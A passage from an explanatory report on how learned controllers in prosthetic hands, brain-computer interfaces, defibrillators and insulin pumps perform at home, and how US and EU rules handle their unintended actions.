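When applying the scheme, Didon and colleagues classed fibrillation as coarse if its amplitude exceeded 200 microvolts and fine if it was between 100 and 200. They classed ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, as rapid at 150 beats a minute or more. The AHA set no pass mark for rhythms where the benefit of a shock is uncertain, so a device's response to them doesn't count for or against it.

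The goals differ because the risks and benefits of a shock differ, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The strictest goal, 99%, applies to normal rhythms, which an inappropriate shock could disrupt. The goal is lower for other rhythms that don't need a shock. Among the shockable rhythms, the AHA sets a higher sensitivity goal for coarse fibrillation than for rapid tachycardia.

These priorities seem to conflict with the FDA summary, which lists potential harms in order of seriousness. Failure to identify a shockable rhythm comes first, while shocking a heart that is still pumping comes seventh out of twelve. Yet the goals allow nearly 10% missed shocks in coarse fibrillation and less than 1% wrong shocks in normal rhythm. One likely reason is that a defibrillator can correct a missed shock at the next analysis, typically after two minutes of chest compressions, but can't undo a shock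 it has delivered. The delay still carries a risk, since Didon and colleagues cite evidence that people who spend longer in fibrillation are less likely to regain circulation. The next analysis also helps less if the same feature of the rhythm causes the same error again, just as a third vote adds little when all three windows contain the same disturbance.

The test recordings contain no interference from movement or other equipment, and three experts have to agree on the rhythm in each one. A device can therefore meet every goal in testing and still make more errors when someone is pressing on the patient's chest.

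## What daily use has shown

When people use a device at home, there are no labels to score its controller against, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own bias.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Hours switched on and commands sent | The device may be on but idle, or the user may wear it only because the trial requires it |
| Recalibration count | How often the user refitted the model | A low count can mean stable control or very little use |
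| Errors marked by the user | Mistakes that the user noticed and reported | Users overlook some mistakes and are too busy to report others |
| Repeated clinic tests | Skill at set tasks before and after weeks at home | Scores also rise with practice, and the user may recalibrate just before the test |
| Diaries and interviews | Activities, complaints and preferences | People forget, and they know which device the researchers are developing |
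| Signals downloaded from the device | What the sensors measured and what the controller did | Experts can rescore a decision only if the signal itself reveals the right answer |

### Pattern recognition against direct control

The strongest evidence from home use of learned prosthesis controllers comes from randomised crossover trials, in which each person uses both control methods in random order. *Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control* reports one from 2017. Eight men with above-elbow amputations, who had all had the nerve-rerouting surgery described earlier, wore a prosthesis with a motorised elbow, wrist, and hook or hand. They used it at home for at least six weeks with pattern recognition and at least six weeks with direct control, which involves no learning.

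In laboratory tests after each home period, the men moved three clothespins in an average of 90 seconds with pattern recognition and 137 seconds with direct control. They also scored higher on the Southampton hand test with pattern recognition, and their scores rose during the weeks at home only with that method. In the block test, they moved slightly more blocks with direct control (15.6 compared with 13.4), but the difference was not significant. Moving blocks doesn't require turning the wrist, so the men didn't have to switch modes, the main inconvenience of direct control.

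Seven of the eight men preferred pattern recognition to direct control. The comparison favoured pattern recognition in one respect, because the men could recalibrate it whenever they liked but couldn't change their direct control settings at home. They also knew which method they were using. Two of the researchers had a financial interest in Coapt, which sells pattern recognition controllers, although the trial used none of its products.

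The men reported that the prosthesis sometimes made unintended movements with pattern recognition. Direct control also caused them, because it could move two joints at once and the men sometimes found it hard to move only one. They considered both methods less reliable as a result. The trial didn't count these movements, so it doesn't show which method produced more.

*User Performance With a Transradial Multi-Articulating Hand Prosthesis* (Simon, Turner and colleagues, 2023) reports the same comparison in people with below-elbow amputations. Participants used a hand with several grips and a commercial Coapt controller in two eight-week home trials, again in random order. With pattern recognition, they used a wider variety of grips and scored higher on the Assessment of Capacity for Myoelectric Control, in which a therapist rates how well someone grips, holds and releases objects during an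 everyday activity. The other tests found no difference.

### Hours of use and recalibration

The 2017 trial logged each man's hours of use and recalibrations. Dividing one by the other gives a different picture from the raw counts.

| Participant | Hours with direct control | Hours with pattern recognition | Recalibrations | Hours of use per recalibration | Preferred method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
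| 1 | 41 | 15 | 7 | 2.1 | Pattern recognition |
| 2 | 280 | 302 | 39 | 7.7 | Pattern recognition |
| 3 | 197 | 184 | 73 | 2.5 | Pattern recognition |
| 4 | 255 | 367 | 56 | 6.6 | Pattern recognition |
| 5 | 91 | 85 | 10 | 8.5 | Pattern recognition |
| 6 | 55 | 28 | 20 | 1.4 | Direct control |
| 7 | 158 | 129 | 18 | 7.1 | Pattern recognition |
| 8 | 33 | 73 | 38 | 1.9 | Pattern recognition |

Average use was similar, at 148 hours with pattern recognition and 139 with direct control. Five of the eight men wore the prosthesis less with pattern recognition, but four of those five preferred pattern recognition. The men said they had left the prosthesis off because of its weight, its battery life, hot weather and sunburn, and none mentioned poor control. Hours of use are therefore a weak guide to how well a controller works.

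Participant 1 recalibrated only seven times, but he used the controller for just 15 hours, so the low count doesn't show that his control was stable. Participant 6 recalibrated most often per hour of wear. He was also the one who preferred direct control, and he did worse with pattern recognition on every test. But participants 1 and 8 recalibrated at nearly the same rate and still preferred pattern recognition. A log doesn't record whether someone recalibrated because the hand had responded incorrectly or because they did so every time they put it on.

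A trial's rules can also change how much people use the device. In *Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control*, a study of nerve surgery for people with below-elbow amputations, participants first had to use the study prosthesis for an average of at least two hours a day. They logged 265 hours over about 70 days, an average of 3.8 hours a day. In the last home period, after the surgery, there was no minimum, and they logged 68 hours over 119 days, an average of 34 minutes a day. One man withdrew because he couldn't meet the requirement, which removed a low user from the results.

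Their scores on the Southampton test rose from 36 to 48 over the same period, so they scored highest when they used the hand least. The surgery and extra practice may both have raised the scores. The participants also owned other prostheses, some with a powered wrist or a hook that suited certain jobs better, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that control was poor. But the hours from the first period clearly overstate how much these people would choose to wear the device.

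Recalibrations fell from an average of 33 in the first period to 11 in the last, but they became more frequent per hour of use, going from about one every 8 hours to one every 6. A manufacturer that reported only the count could present this as a two-thirds improvement.

### Accuracy from home calibrations

At home, the controller has labeled data only during calibration, because the wearer is then following prompts. Simon and colleagues estimated accuracy from the calibrations their participants recorded during the home trials, and found an average of 81.5% across three to five grips.

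*Myoelectric prosthesis hand grasp control* reports an error of 3.2% with four grips in laboratory recordings made before surgery, or nearly 97% accuracy. The difference of about 15 points can't all be due to the home. The researchers stuck 32 pairs of fresh, gelled electrodes to each forearm, then searched for the four pairs that gave the lowest error, whereas a prosthesis has to work with the electrodes built into its socket. They also chose the grips that were easiest to tell apart, which aren't necessarily the most useful.

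Some home calibrations were also faulty. The O&P EDGE's *Study Tests In-Home Pattern Recognition Prosthetic Control* reports that the researchers found electrical noise in some and mistimed contractions in others. When a user contracts late, a classifier that correctly detects relaxed muscle can be marked wrong, and nobody was there to ask the user to try again.

The 81.5% still comes from prompted contractions, so it doesn't measure the controller's accuracy in daily use. But Simon and colleagues judged the signals good enough to provide control at least as good as direct control. This fits the earlier finding that people can get useful control from a classifier with mediocre offline accuracy.

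### A user who marked the errors

Mastinu, Ahlberg and colleagues (2018), in *An Alternative Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Approach for the Control of Hand Prostheses*, tried to obtain the missing labels from the wearer. Their participant was born without one hand and had used conventional myoelectric prostheses for about twenty years. The participant spent five days wearing a prosthesis with a linear discriminant classifier and a row of buttons on the socket. When the hand made a wrong movement, the participant pressed a button, the controller paused, and the participant indicated the intended movement.

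The buttons recorded the movement the wearer intended but not the one the hand made. To reconstruct it, the researchers looked at the three seconds before each press and took the most frequent label other than the intended one. They counted every movement without a nearby press as correct. The resulting accuracy therefore depends on the wearer noticing each error and having time to report it, which is difficult during tasks such as holding a hot pan.

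The largest gap in the data was that false activations weren't logged, because the hardware gave the wearer no way to indicate that they had intended to rest. These errors may matter most for safety, since the wearer isn't expecting the hand to move.

The most common error in the log was that the controller selected a pointing grip when the wearer tried to open the hand. Both movements use the muscles that extend the fingers, so their signals are similar. The wearer also noticed that many errors occurred while the arm was moving or in an unusual position, even though each morning's calibration covered three arm positions.

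Errors per hour fell over the five days, which Mastinu and colleagues attribute to practice. But the socket was too tight and caused numbness and then pain, so the wearer used the prosthesis for only about four and a half hours on each of the last two days, compared with about eight on each of the others. The hourly rate accounts for the shorter days but not for any change in what the wearer did with the hand.

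The researchers describe errors in opening and closing as relatively infrequent, but the wearer came to distrust those commands and watched the hand more closely than with direct control. An error rate doesn't measure this distrust or the extra attention. Mastinu and colleagues ask whether anyone would trust a hand that drops one cup of hot coffee in every hundred.

### A robot controlled by paralysed muscles

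In the more recent *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) recorded muscle signals from two people with spinal cord injuries. One of them, a 39-year-old man, then used these signals to control a separate wheeled robot with an arm and gripper in his own home over twelve days.

Some nerve signals can still reach a paralysed muscle, even if they are too weak to produce a useful movement. One man wore a fabric sleeve on each forearm, each with 128 electrodes. When he tried to bend or turn a wrist, a neural network for that arm classified the attempt, and a robot drove, reached or gripped accordingly. He used it to drink from a cup, wipe his face and fetch a drink from the kitchen.

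The researchers spent the first five days adapting the controller to him. The network for his right arm had trouble with five gestures, so they reduced the set to three and kept five on the left. Over the next seven days, test accuracy averaged 98.0% on the right and 90.9% on the left. Accuracy was higher on the right partly because choosing between three gestures is easier.

Yang and colleagues recorded these figures in a home, but the figures are in-session accuracies, measured on the last tenth of the prompted attempts at each gesture. The sleeves later shifted and their contact with the skin changed, and the researchers retrained the networks a median of twice a day, whenever they saw control getting worse. The averages don't include the accuracy just before retraining, when it was probably lowest. They fairly describe a controller used with an engineer present, but not one that the user's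 family has to maintain.

To prevent unintended movement, the study also tested a controller that averaged the network's confidence over successive decisions and acted only when at least 6 of the last 11 agreed. In tests with prompted gestures, this cut the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.1% on the left and from 8.3% to 0.5% on the right. On the recordings, the same method raised accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.5 points. Most false decisions must have come in runs too short to make up 6 of 11, unlike the errors in Odeyemi and Zhang's recordings that lasted for a whole grasp. The method also delayed the robot's response by roughly a quarter to almost half a second.

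Yang and colleagues describe unintended movements during use as rare and usually small, but they give no count. In one control error, the robot's arm and wrist touched the man's torso. He was unhurt, and the researchers note that the robot is light and that its motors stop when they meet too much resistance. A laser sensor slowed the wheels near obstacles, but the arm had no comparable protection against collisions. A researcher stayed nearby to stop the robot if needed, so the study shows supervised use in a home rather than field performance.

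Each day, the man took about 33 seconds less to fetch the cup and drink from it. The accuracy of the networks hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from his practice.

### Brain-computer interfaces at home

Records of home use are much longer for brain-computer interfaces than for the robot, but they come from very few people. The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* mentions a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, who used an implant independently at home for about seven years. Another person with ALS controlled computer applications with six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* reports that the seven-year user had an accuracy of about 89% in an early study covering 262 days of use. These systems had to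 distinguish only a few commands, so they could tolerate more drift than one that has to recognise thousands of words.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by a man with ALS who can no longer speak clearly. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tries to talk, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he intends, and language models turn them into words on a screen, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Another learned decoder moves a computer cursor when he imagines moving his hand.

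At first, a research assistant had to be present. From day 281 after the operation, his care partners could connect the equipment themselves, which took about 20 minutes. He then used it on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day. That comes to about 3,500 unsupervised hours, including some time when the system was on but idle. The paper's abstract reports more than 3,800 hours of home use without researchers, but that total includes the earlier sessions with the assistant.

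The system was less accurate in the participant's conversations than in tests. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, it got more than 99% of words right if he voiced them and 96.5% if he only mouthed them. He found silent speech less tiring and came to prefer it. In personal use, he rated 53.3% of 183,060 sentences as completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly right. These three groups add up to the 92% reported in the abstract.

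The two results use different units, because a single wrong word spoils a sentence. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors were independent, a word accuracy of 96.5% would make

0.965^10.7 ≈ 0.68

or 68% of sentences completely right, and an accuracy of 99% would make about 90% right. He reported 53.3%. Sentence length therefore explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The remaining gap is probably larger than this calculation suggests, because errors that cluster in a few sentences would leave more of the others intact.

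Card and colleagues found that fatigue, speaking speed, sentence length and topic all affected the participant's accuracy at home. He also talked in long stretches, once producing 215 words in a single correct utterance, whereas the test sentences came one at a time. He used an older decoder for most of the study, until the team switched to a better one around day 600, so the average over all sentences understates how well the final version works.

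The user's ratings are better evidence than most home data, because he knew what he had tried to say and could compare it with the text. He also had instructions to mark a sentence as correct only if every word was, down to a plural "s". Words on a screen are easy to check this way, but having the wearer of a prosthetic hand confirm each grasp would make the hand too slow to use.

The same ratings helped keep the system accurate, because sentences he confirmed became training data for later versions. The decoder also kept adjusting itself in the background during use. The two years of good performance therefore came from a model that kept changing. The cursor still needed explicit calibration every day, though a new decoder reduced the total calibration time from about 17 minutes to 9. Card and colleagues also found that the pattern of electrode activity during speech stayed fairly similar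 over 18 months, which made decoding easier.

### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

The field performance of automated external defibrillators is better documented because the heart signal they store contains most of the information needed to judge their decisions. After an emergency, experts can examine the recording and decide whether the rhythm required a shock, without needing to know what anyone intended.

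In the patient recordings that Didon and colleagues analysed, the Schiller device met the American Heart Association's goals for coarse fibrillation and normal rhythm, even though those goals apply to clean test recordings. It did so partly because rescuers paused compressions for the second analysis, which restored test conditions. A prosthesis cannot make its wearer hold still with the arm in the calibration posture.

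A defibrillator also has to work on each new patient without calibration, through newly applied pads. A test on recordings from many people therefore already includes the kind of change that lowers a prosthesis controller's accuracy at the next session. Engineers have traditionally written the decision rules by hand, so this record doesn't establish that a learned classifier would do equally well, although one could go through the same review.

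Controllers for automated insulin delivery are also mostly designed by hand, although some adapt to their users. The glucose sensor that guides the pump also measures the outcome, usually as the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. No prosthesis study has a comparable measure, which researchers can calculate the same way for a pivotal trial (the main study behind a device's approval) and for thousands of people who upload their data from home.

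However, the users in the two datasets can differ. Trial participants get training and regular contact with the researchers. Home datasets leave out people who never upload their readings and lose those who give up on the device, so the average can rise over time without any user's control improving. They also usually lack a control group, which makes it hard to separate the algorithm's effect from that of a new pump or more attention to diet.

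Time in range also measures the patient's state rather than the controller's decisions. If the pump delivers unneeded insulin and the patient eats something in time, their glucose may stay in range, and the unintended dose doesn't affect the score. Sensor errors are harder to detect because the pump's dosing and its score both depend on the same readings. If a sensor reads 25% too high, a true glucose level of 64 mg/dL, which is close to needing urgent treatment, appears as 80. The pump may keep delivering insulin, and the record counts the time as in range.

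## How regulators treat unintended action

Regulators have to decide whether a device may go on sale before anyone knows how it performs in thousands of homes. They ask how the device could hurt someone, how likely and serious the harm would be, and what the manufacturer has done to prevent it. The accuracy of the model inside the device is one piece of evidence in that assessment, and regulators don't usually set a minimum for it. The same error rate could be acceptable in a prosthetic hand used mostly to hold light objects such as toothbrushes and unacceptable in a prosthetic leg that supports its wearer on the stairs.

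### A dropped cup in a risk analysis

Manufacturers usually base this assessment on ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. In the standard's terms, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has added its controls.

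| Step | Entry for an unintended grip release |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The hand can open when the wearer doesn't want it to |
| Sequence of events | An electrode lifts off the skin, the classifier labels the noise "hand open", and the motor runs |
| Hazardous situation | The hand opens while it is holding hot coffee above the wearer's lap |
| Harm | A burn |
| Risk control | The hand locks after gripping an object and opens only after a longer, deliberate signal |
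| Residual risk | Burns that still happen because an error lasts long enough to release the lock |

The manufacturer then estimates how often the harm will occur. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hand opens by itself once in every 20 hours of wear. Someone who wears it eight hours a day will have 146 unintended openings a year. If the hand is holding a hot drink for 0.5% of that time, and one spill in ten causes a burn, the expected number of burns per wearer is

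146 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.073 a year

or 73 a year among 1,000 wearers. An accuracy test helps only with the first factor, and only if it measures false openings per hour. The second depends on what people do with the hand, and the third on how hot the coffee is and where it lands. The calculation also assumes that errors are equally likely at any time. They may be more common while the wearer is holding something, because the muscles are active and the weight shifts the socket.

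ISO 14971 ranks safer design first among the possible controls, followed by protective features such as the lock, then warnings and training. If the lock prevents nine unintended openings out of ten, about 7 burns a year remain among the 1,000 wearers. But the lock could stop someone from letting go of a hot pan, and the standard requires manufacturers to check whether a control creates new risks. They then have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given the benefits of the device.

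### Guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces

The FDA recommends a risk analysis in its 2021 guidance for companies and researchers who want to test implanted brain-computer interfaces in people with paralysis or an amputation. The FDA asks for a table of all the potential causes of each risk, the measures against them, and the reasons the remaining risk is acceptable.

The guidance covers implants in the brain and peripheral nerves, and the equipment they control, such as a prosthetic arm, a wheelchair or a computer. It does not cover devices without an implant, such as EEG systems with electrodes on the scalp and the usual prosthetic hand with electrodes on the skin.

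FDA guidance isn't binding, and a company can take a different approach if it satisfies the law. The agency also describes this document as its initial thinking on an emerging technology, and says that thinking may change as more information becomes available.

The FDA recommends studying these implants in realistic home environments, because laboratory conditions may not reflect the risks and benefits of actual use. At home, a user may depend on a caregiver to attach the electrodes, start the system and contact the doctor. The study should assess the caregiver's safety and whether they have the time, attention and physical ability to help. Researchers should also describe how they will train users and caregivers, and how they will check whether the training worked. Heather Dean of the FDA said in the agency's 2021 webinar on the guidance, *Implanted BCI Devices for Patients with Paralysis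 or Amputation*, that more and more applications involved home use by patients.

By this standard, a study in someone's home isn't enough if engineers do work that a caregiver would later have to do. In the robot study from the previous section, researchers were on hand to retrain the networks. Card and colleagues' speech system is closer to what the FDA recommends, because the user's care partners learned to connect it themselves.

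The FDA also recommends at least one year of follow-up, mainly because electrodes can lose their ability to detect signals over time, researchers have little data on their long-term effectiveness, and animal studies may not predict how they will perform in people. A year is also long enough for a decoder to drift. But if an engineer retrains the decoder every morning, a year of good results doesn't show how the device would work without an engineer.

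When software controls a wheelchair or a prosthetic arm, the FDA wants the risk analysis to include hazards from the software and from updates to the algorithm. The FDA's quality rules also require manufacturers to verify and validate software changes. This is fairly simple when a company releases a new version twice a year. But a decoder that adjusts itself during use, like Card and colleagues', may change many times a day, so the manufacturer would have to validate the update process instead of each new version of the model.

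Another recommendation is that no single component failure should cause an unacceptable risk. This works well for a broken wire or a dead battery, but a classifier can choose the wrong movement while every component is working. The FDA recognises that a device can be hazardous even when it meets its specifications, but it makes this point about user errors, such as misunderstanding the device's output.

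### Guidance on closed-loop control

The FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that regulate a physiologic variable, such as blood glucose, blood pressure or the depth of anaesthesia. It excludes an ordinary motorised prosthetic hand, because the hand's position isn't a physiologic variable. Implanted stimulators and pacemakers that use closed-loop control may raise additional issues that the guidance doesn't cover.

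Much of the FDA's guidance concerns disturbances, which are events that can change how a patient responds to treatment, such as a meal, a change of position or another drug. Responses also differ between patients, and a patient's own response can change with the time of day or as a disease progresses. The FDA recommends that manufacturers establish how large these variations can be under normal and worst-case conditions, then verify that the device still meets its specifications. For a learned controller, this is partly a test of distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in use.

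The FDA also warns that people who supervise the device may believe it without checking, which is called automation bias. They may also monitor the patient less carefully, lose track of what the device is doing, or forget how to provide the treatment themselves. For example, a device may keep a vital sign stable by steadily increasing the treatment. The alarm that would have sounded without the device then stays silent, and staff may not notice that the patient is getting worse. The FDA therefore recommends showing how much treatment the device has delivered and warning users when it approaches its safe limits.

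Prosthesis users may have the opposite problem, like the participant in Mastinu and colleagues' study who came to distrust the hand.

A fallback mode is the simpler or inactive state that a device enters when it detects a fault. If a sensor comes loose, for instance, a drug pump could alert the user and keep delivering the drug at a preset rate. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how long the user needs to react and whether they know what to do. An FDA (2025) clearance letter for the algorithm in the Omnipod 5 insulin pump describes a manual mode in which the algorithm is disabled and the pump delivers insulin without automatic adjustments.

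A fallback mode doesn't help if the device fails to detect the fault, for example when a classifier assigns high confidence to a wrong label. Limits on the output are more general because they apply whatever caused the error. The FDA suggests limiting the amount of drug or energy delivered, how quickly that amount can change, and the total over time, including any dose that hasn't yet taken effect. A prosthetic hand could similarly have a limit on its speed or grip force, although these limits wouldn't stop it from dropping a cup.

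The guidance is much less detailed on machine learning. If a controller uses it, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it, and how they divided the data between training and testing. They should also explain how the patients and methods in their study represent the intended patients and use. But the FDA says it doesn't intend to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their test plans with the agency.

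These questions could expose the problems with random windows and in-session tests described earlier. However, the guidance doesn't require manufacturers to hold out data from a later session or a new group of patients. Reviewers therefore have to notice how the manufacturer split the data, judge whether an in-session accuracy is acceptable, and ask for a better test if it isn't.

### Binding rules for arms, exoskeletons and insulin

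The binding requirements depend on the device's class, from I for the lowest risk to III for the highest. eCFR's *External limb prosthetic component*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, puts the powered hand, wrist and elbow components of prostheses in class I. Manufacturers of these components generally don't have to notify the FDA before selling them. They are also exempt from most of the FDA's manufacturing-quality requirements, but still have to keep records and complaint files.

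Class II devices often have to meet special controls, which are binding requirements for one type of device. The FDA wrote three relevant sets after companies asked it to classify new products, namely the DEKA Arm, the ReWalk exoskeleton for people with paralysed or weakened legs, and the Control-IQ insulin algorithm. Later manufacturers of each type of device have to meet the same requirements.

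FDA's *Classification of the Upper Extremity Prosthesis* (2016) applies to a prosthesis that can power more than two movements at once, including a powered elbow or shoulder, through controls that aren't implanted. FDA's *Product Classification* database lists a version controlled by EMG from the skin. The hand and wrist that Miller and colleagues used don't fit this definition because they have no powered elbow and make one movement at a time. The definition doesn't depend on whether the controller is learned, so a simple hand with a learned classifier may reach the market without FDA review, while a more complex arm with hand-written control rules would need it.

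The exoskeleton rule is in the Federal Register (2015), and the insulin rule is in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A glycemic controller calculates insulin doses from glucose readings and sends commands to a pump.

| | Powered arm | Powered exoskeleton | Automated glycemic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended action that the FDA names | Unintended motion and gripping malfunction | Malfunction that causes unanticipated operation, such as unintended movement | Inappropriate drug delivery that harms the patient |
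| Measures listed against it | Bench, electrical and software tests, and labelling | Clinical testing and training, with bench, electrical and software tests and labelling | Clinical data, software validation, user training, and labelling on compatible drugs |
| What clinical evidence must cover | Safe and effective use, adverse events, and the accuracy of features and safeguards | Safe and effective use, with the necessary supervision and representative obstacles and terrain | Performance in the intended patients and in clinically relevant situations |
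| Event log | Not specified | Not specified | Commands, malfunctions, alarms and connections |
| Maximum error rate | None | None | None |

In its rule for the arm, the FDA lists clinical studies only as a measure against use error. Another part of the rule requires clinical testing of the arm's features and safeguards, so a manufacturer can't rely on bench tests alone. But many of the measures against unintended motion, such as tests for water exposure, battery failure and electromagnetic interference, are meant to find hardware faults and wouldn't reveal a classifier that mistakes a raised arm for an attempt to open the hand. The manufacturer must also test the arm's commands in simulated use under worst-case conditions. Those tests could reveal the error, but only if the conditions include different arm positions and a socket that the wearer has taken off and put back on.

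The review of the DEKA Arm covered ways to prevent or stop unintended movements, according to Today's Medical Developments, a trade publication. About 90% of people in a study of the arm could use it to do things they couldn't do with their existing prosthesis, such as using keys or preparing food. A regulator would weigh that benefit against the remaining risk.

The exoskeleton rule is more specific about field conditions. The manufacturer must clinically test a device for outdoor use with the kind of terrain and obstacles users will meet, and state in the labelling the level of supervision during testing. A clinician can then see whether good results came from walking outdoors unsupervised or from walking in a corridor with a therapist on each side. The manufacturer must also provide a training programme that teaches the clinician, the user and a companion to recognise safe places to use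 the device.

The insulin rule has the most extensive requirements for unintended action. Manufacturers must trace every hazard to a control and show that they validated that control in the final design. The controller must remain safe if it loses contact with the pump or sensor or receives data outside the specified limits. If the FDA considers it necessary, manufacturers must also collect data after the device goes on sale to confirm that real-world use is safe and to look for rare harms.

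None of the three rules sets a maximum rate of unintended actions, although the American Heart Association's goals for defibrillators show that numerical targets are possible. For a prosthetic arm, a limit on false activations per hour of rest would be easier to test than a limit on wrong movements.

### Reports, recalls and updates after sale

Once a device is on sale in the United States, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause death or serious injury if it recurred. The reporting rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

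This definition is hard to apply to a classifier with a known error rate. Suppose a prosthetic hand opens by itself over a sink and drops a glass, which breaks. The manufacturer could argue that the hand met its specification, which allowed for occasional wrong movements, and that nobody was likely to be seriously hurt. The wearer could reasonably answer that a hand that drops a glass isn't performing as intended. If the hand opened while the wearer was on a ladder, the risk of serious injury would be much clearer.

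Manufacturers never hear about many errors. Someone whose prosthetic hand responds incorrectly might recalibrate it and carry on. At their next visit to a prosthetist, they might complain that the hand is unreliable, but they would probably not report how many unintended movements it made.

Manufacturers can report some malfunctions in groups instead of individually, but not deaths or serious injuries. Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA data, lists powered exoskeletons as eligible for this summary reporting. Summaries reduce paperwork, but they can leave out details that would help outsiders tell whether several similar unintended movements had the same cause.

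In automated insulin delivery, the sensor, controller and pump may come from different companies, so if a patient gets too much insulin, each company could assume that another is responsible. The FDA identifies unreported malfunctions and failure to find their cause as risks in their own right. It therefore requires a plan for who investigates complaints and reports harm, as well as an event log. Investigators could use the log to distinguish a false glucose reading from a wrong dosing decision or a pump that didn't carry out its command.

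A manufacturer may have to recall a device that breaks the rules or poses a risk to health. A software update can sometimes correct the device without users having to send it back. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

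That pattern is consistent with inadequate testing, but it doesn't show that more clinical validation would have prevented the recalls. Companies with many users may discover more faults, and some kinds of device may be easier to authorise without a clinical study and also more likely to need corrections. Most AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list analyse medical images and don't drive an actuator, so the study is only indirect evidence about prostheses and insulin pumps.

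Updating a model can fix such faults, but it can also introduce new ones. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

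A change control plan for a powered arm might allow the company to retrain its model every six months on data from new users. The company could commit to releasing the update only if false activations per hour didn't increase in a later session with people who weren't in the training data. A plan that relied on overall accuracy would be weaker, because an update could recognize common grips better while making the hand open more often at rest. Change control plans don't add a safeguard for class I hands that need no FDA review.

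In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including how to detect a decline over time. The request doesn't require manufacturers to monitor performance. For prostheses, any future requirement would have to deal with the lack of labels in data from home use.

### Medical device and AI law in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout a device's life. It puts closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators in class III, the highest risk class, when the device's own diagnosis largely determines the treatment. An independent organisation (a notified body) must assess them before sale. In contrast, the FDA put Control-IQ in its middle risk class. External prosthetic hands are generally in Europe's lowest risk class, and their manufacturers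 can declare conformity themselves.

European manufacturers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty could apply if a software update made a prosthetic hand open unintentionally twice as often, even if nobody had been seriously injured. To detect the increase, the manufacturer would need to know how often the hand opened unintentionally before the update.

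The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on performance after sale. If a system continues to learn during use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will distort later training. This last requirement is relevant to controllers that learn from their own labels, because learning this way made the model worse in one of Odeyemi and Zhang's experiments.

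The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a manufacturer could state a high in-session figure that is a poor predictor of performance the next day, unless the assessor asks for a more relevant test. As adopted, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs an independent assessment. This leaves out most class I prosthetic hands, just as the American rules exempt them from review.

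These high-risk duties don't yet apply. The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission's original proposal applied the later date to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation still requires manufacturers to control risks from unintended action.

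### Too weak, or too slow and costly

The best argument that these rules are too weak is that none of them directly requires companies to measure unintended action in daily use. A company can describe its training data, test its motors and warn users about hot drinks without finding out how often the hand opens by itself at home. The FDA's most relevant recommendation, to study devices in realistic home settings, isn't binding and covers only implants. Because of the class I exemption, the devices with the best-documented loss of accuracy between sessions may also get no FDA review before sale.

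Lighter rules for prosthetic hands than for insulin pumps are arguably proportionate, because a hand usually can't cause as much harm and wearers can see it move and take it off. These are reasonable grounds for a lower regulatory class, but they are less convincing for false activations, which happen when the wearer isn't expecting any movement.

The argument against stricter rules is that they would delay useful devices and make them more expensive. By law, the FDA has 120 days to decide on a request to classify a new type of device. It took longer than that on all three requests that led to the special controls.

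| Device | Request | Decision | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEKA Arm | 15 June 2012 | 9 May 2014 | 693 |
| ReWalk | 22 June 2013 | 26 June 2014 | 369 |
| Control-IQ | 15 July 2019 | 13 December 2019 | 151 |

These are calendar days, so they can include time the FDA spent waiting for a company to answer questions. They exclude the earlier work of building and testing the device. Nearly two years is a long wait for someone who could have used the DEKA Arm to feed themselves. A small company may not survive such a delay, particularly if only a few thousand people need its product.

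People differ in how much risk they will accept. In its brain-computer interface guidance, the FDA notes that someone with quadriplegia may accept more risk from a brain implant than someone who has lost one limb, and that daily calibration, fatigue and inconsistent performance can affect that choice. A rule that kept every imperfect device off the market would take the choice away from patients, but to choose well they need to know how often the device acts when the user didn't intend it to.

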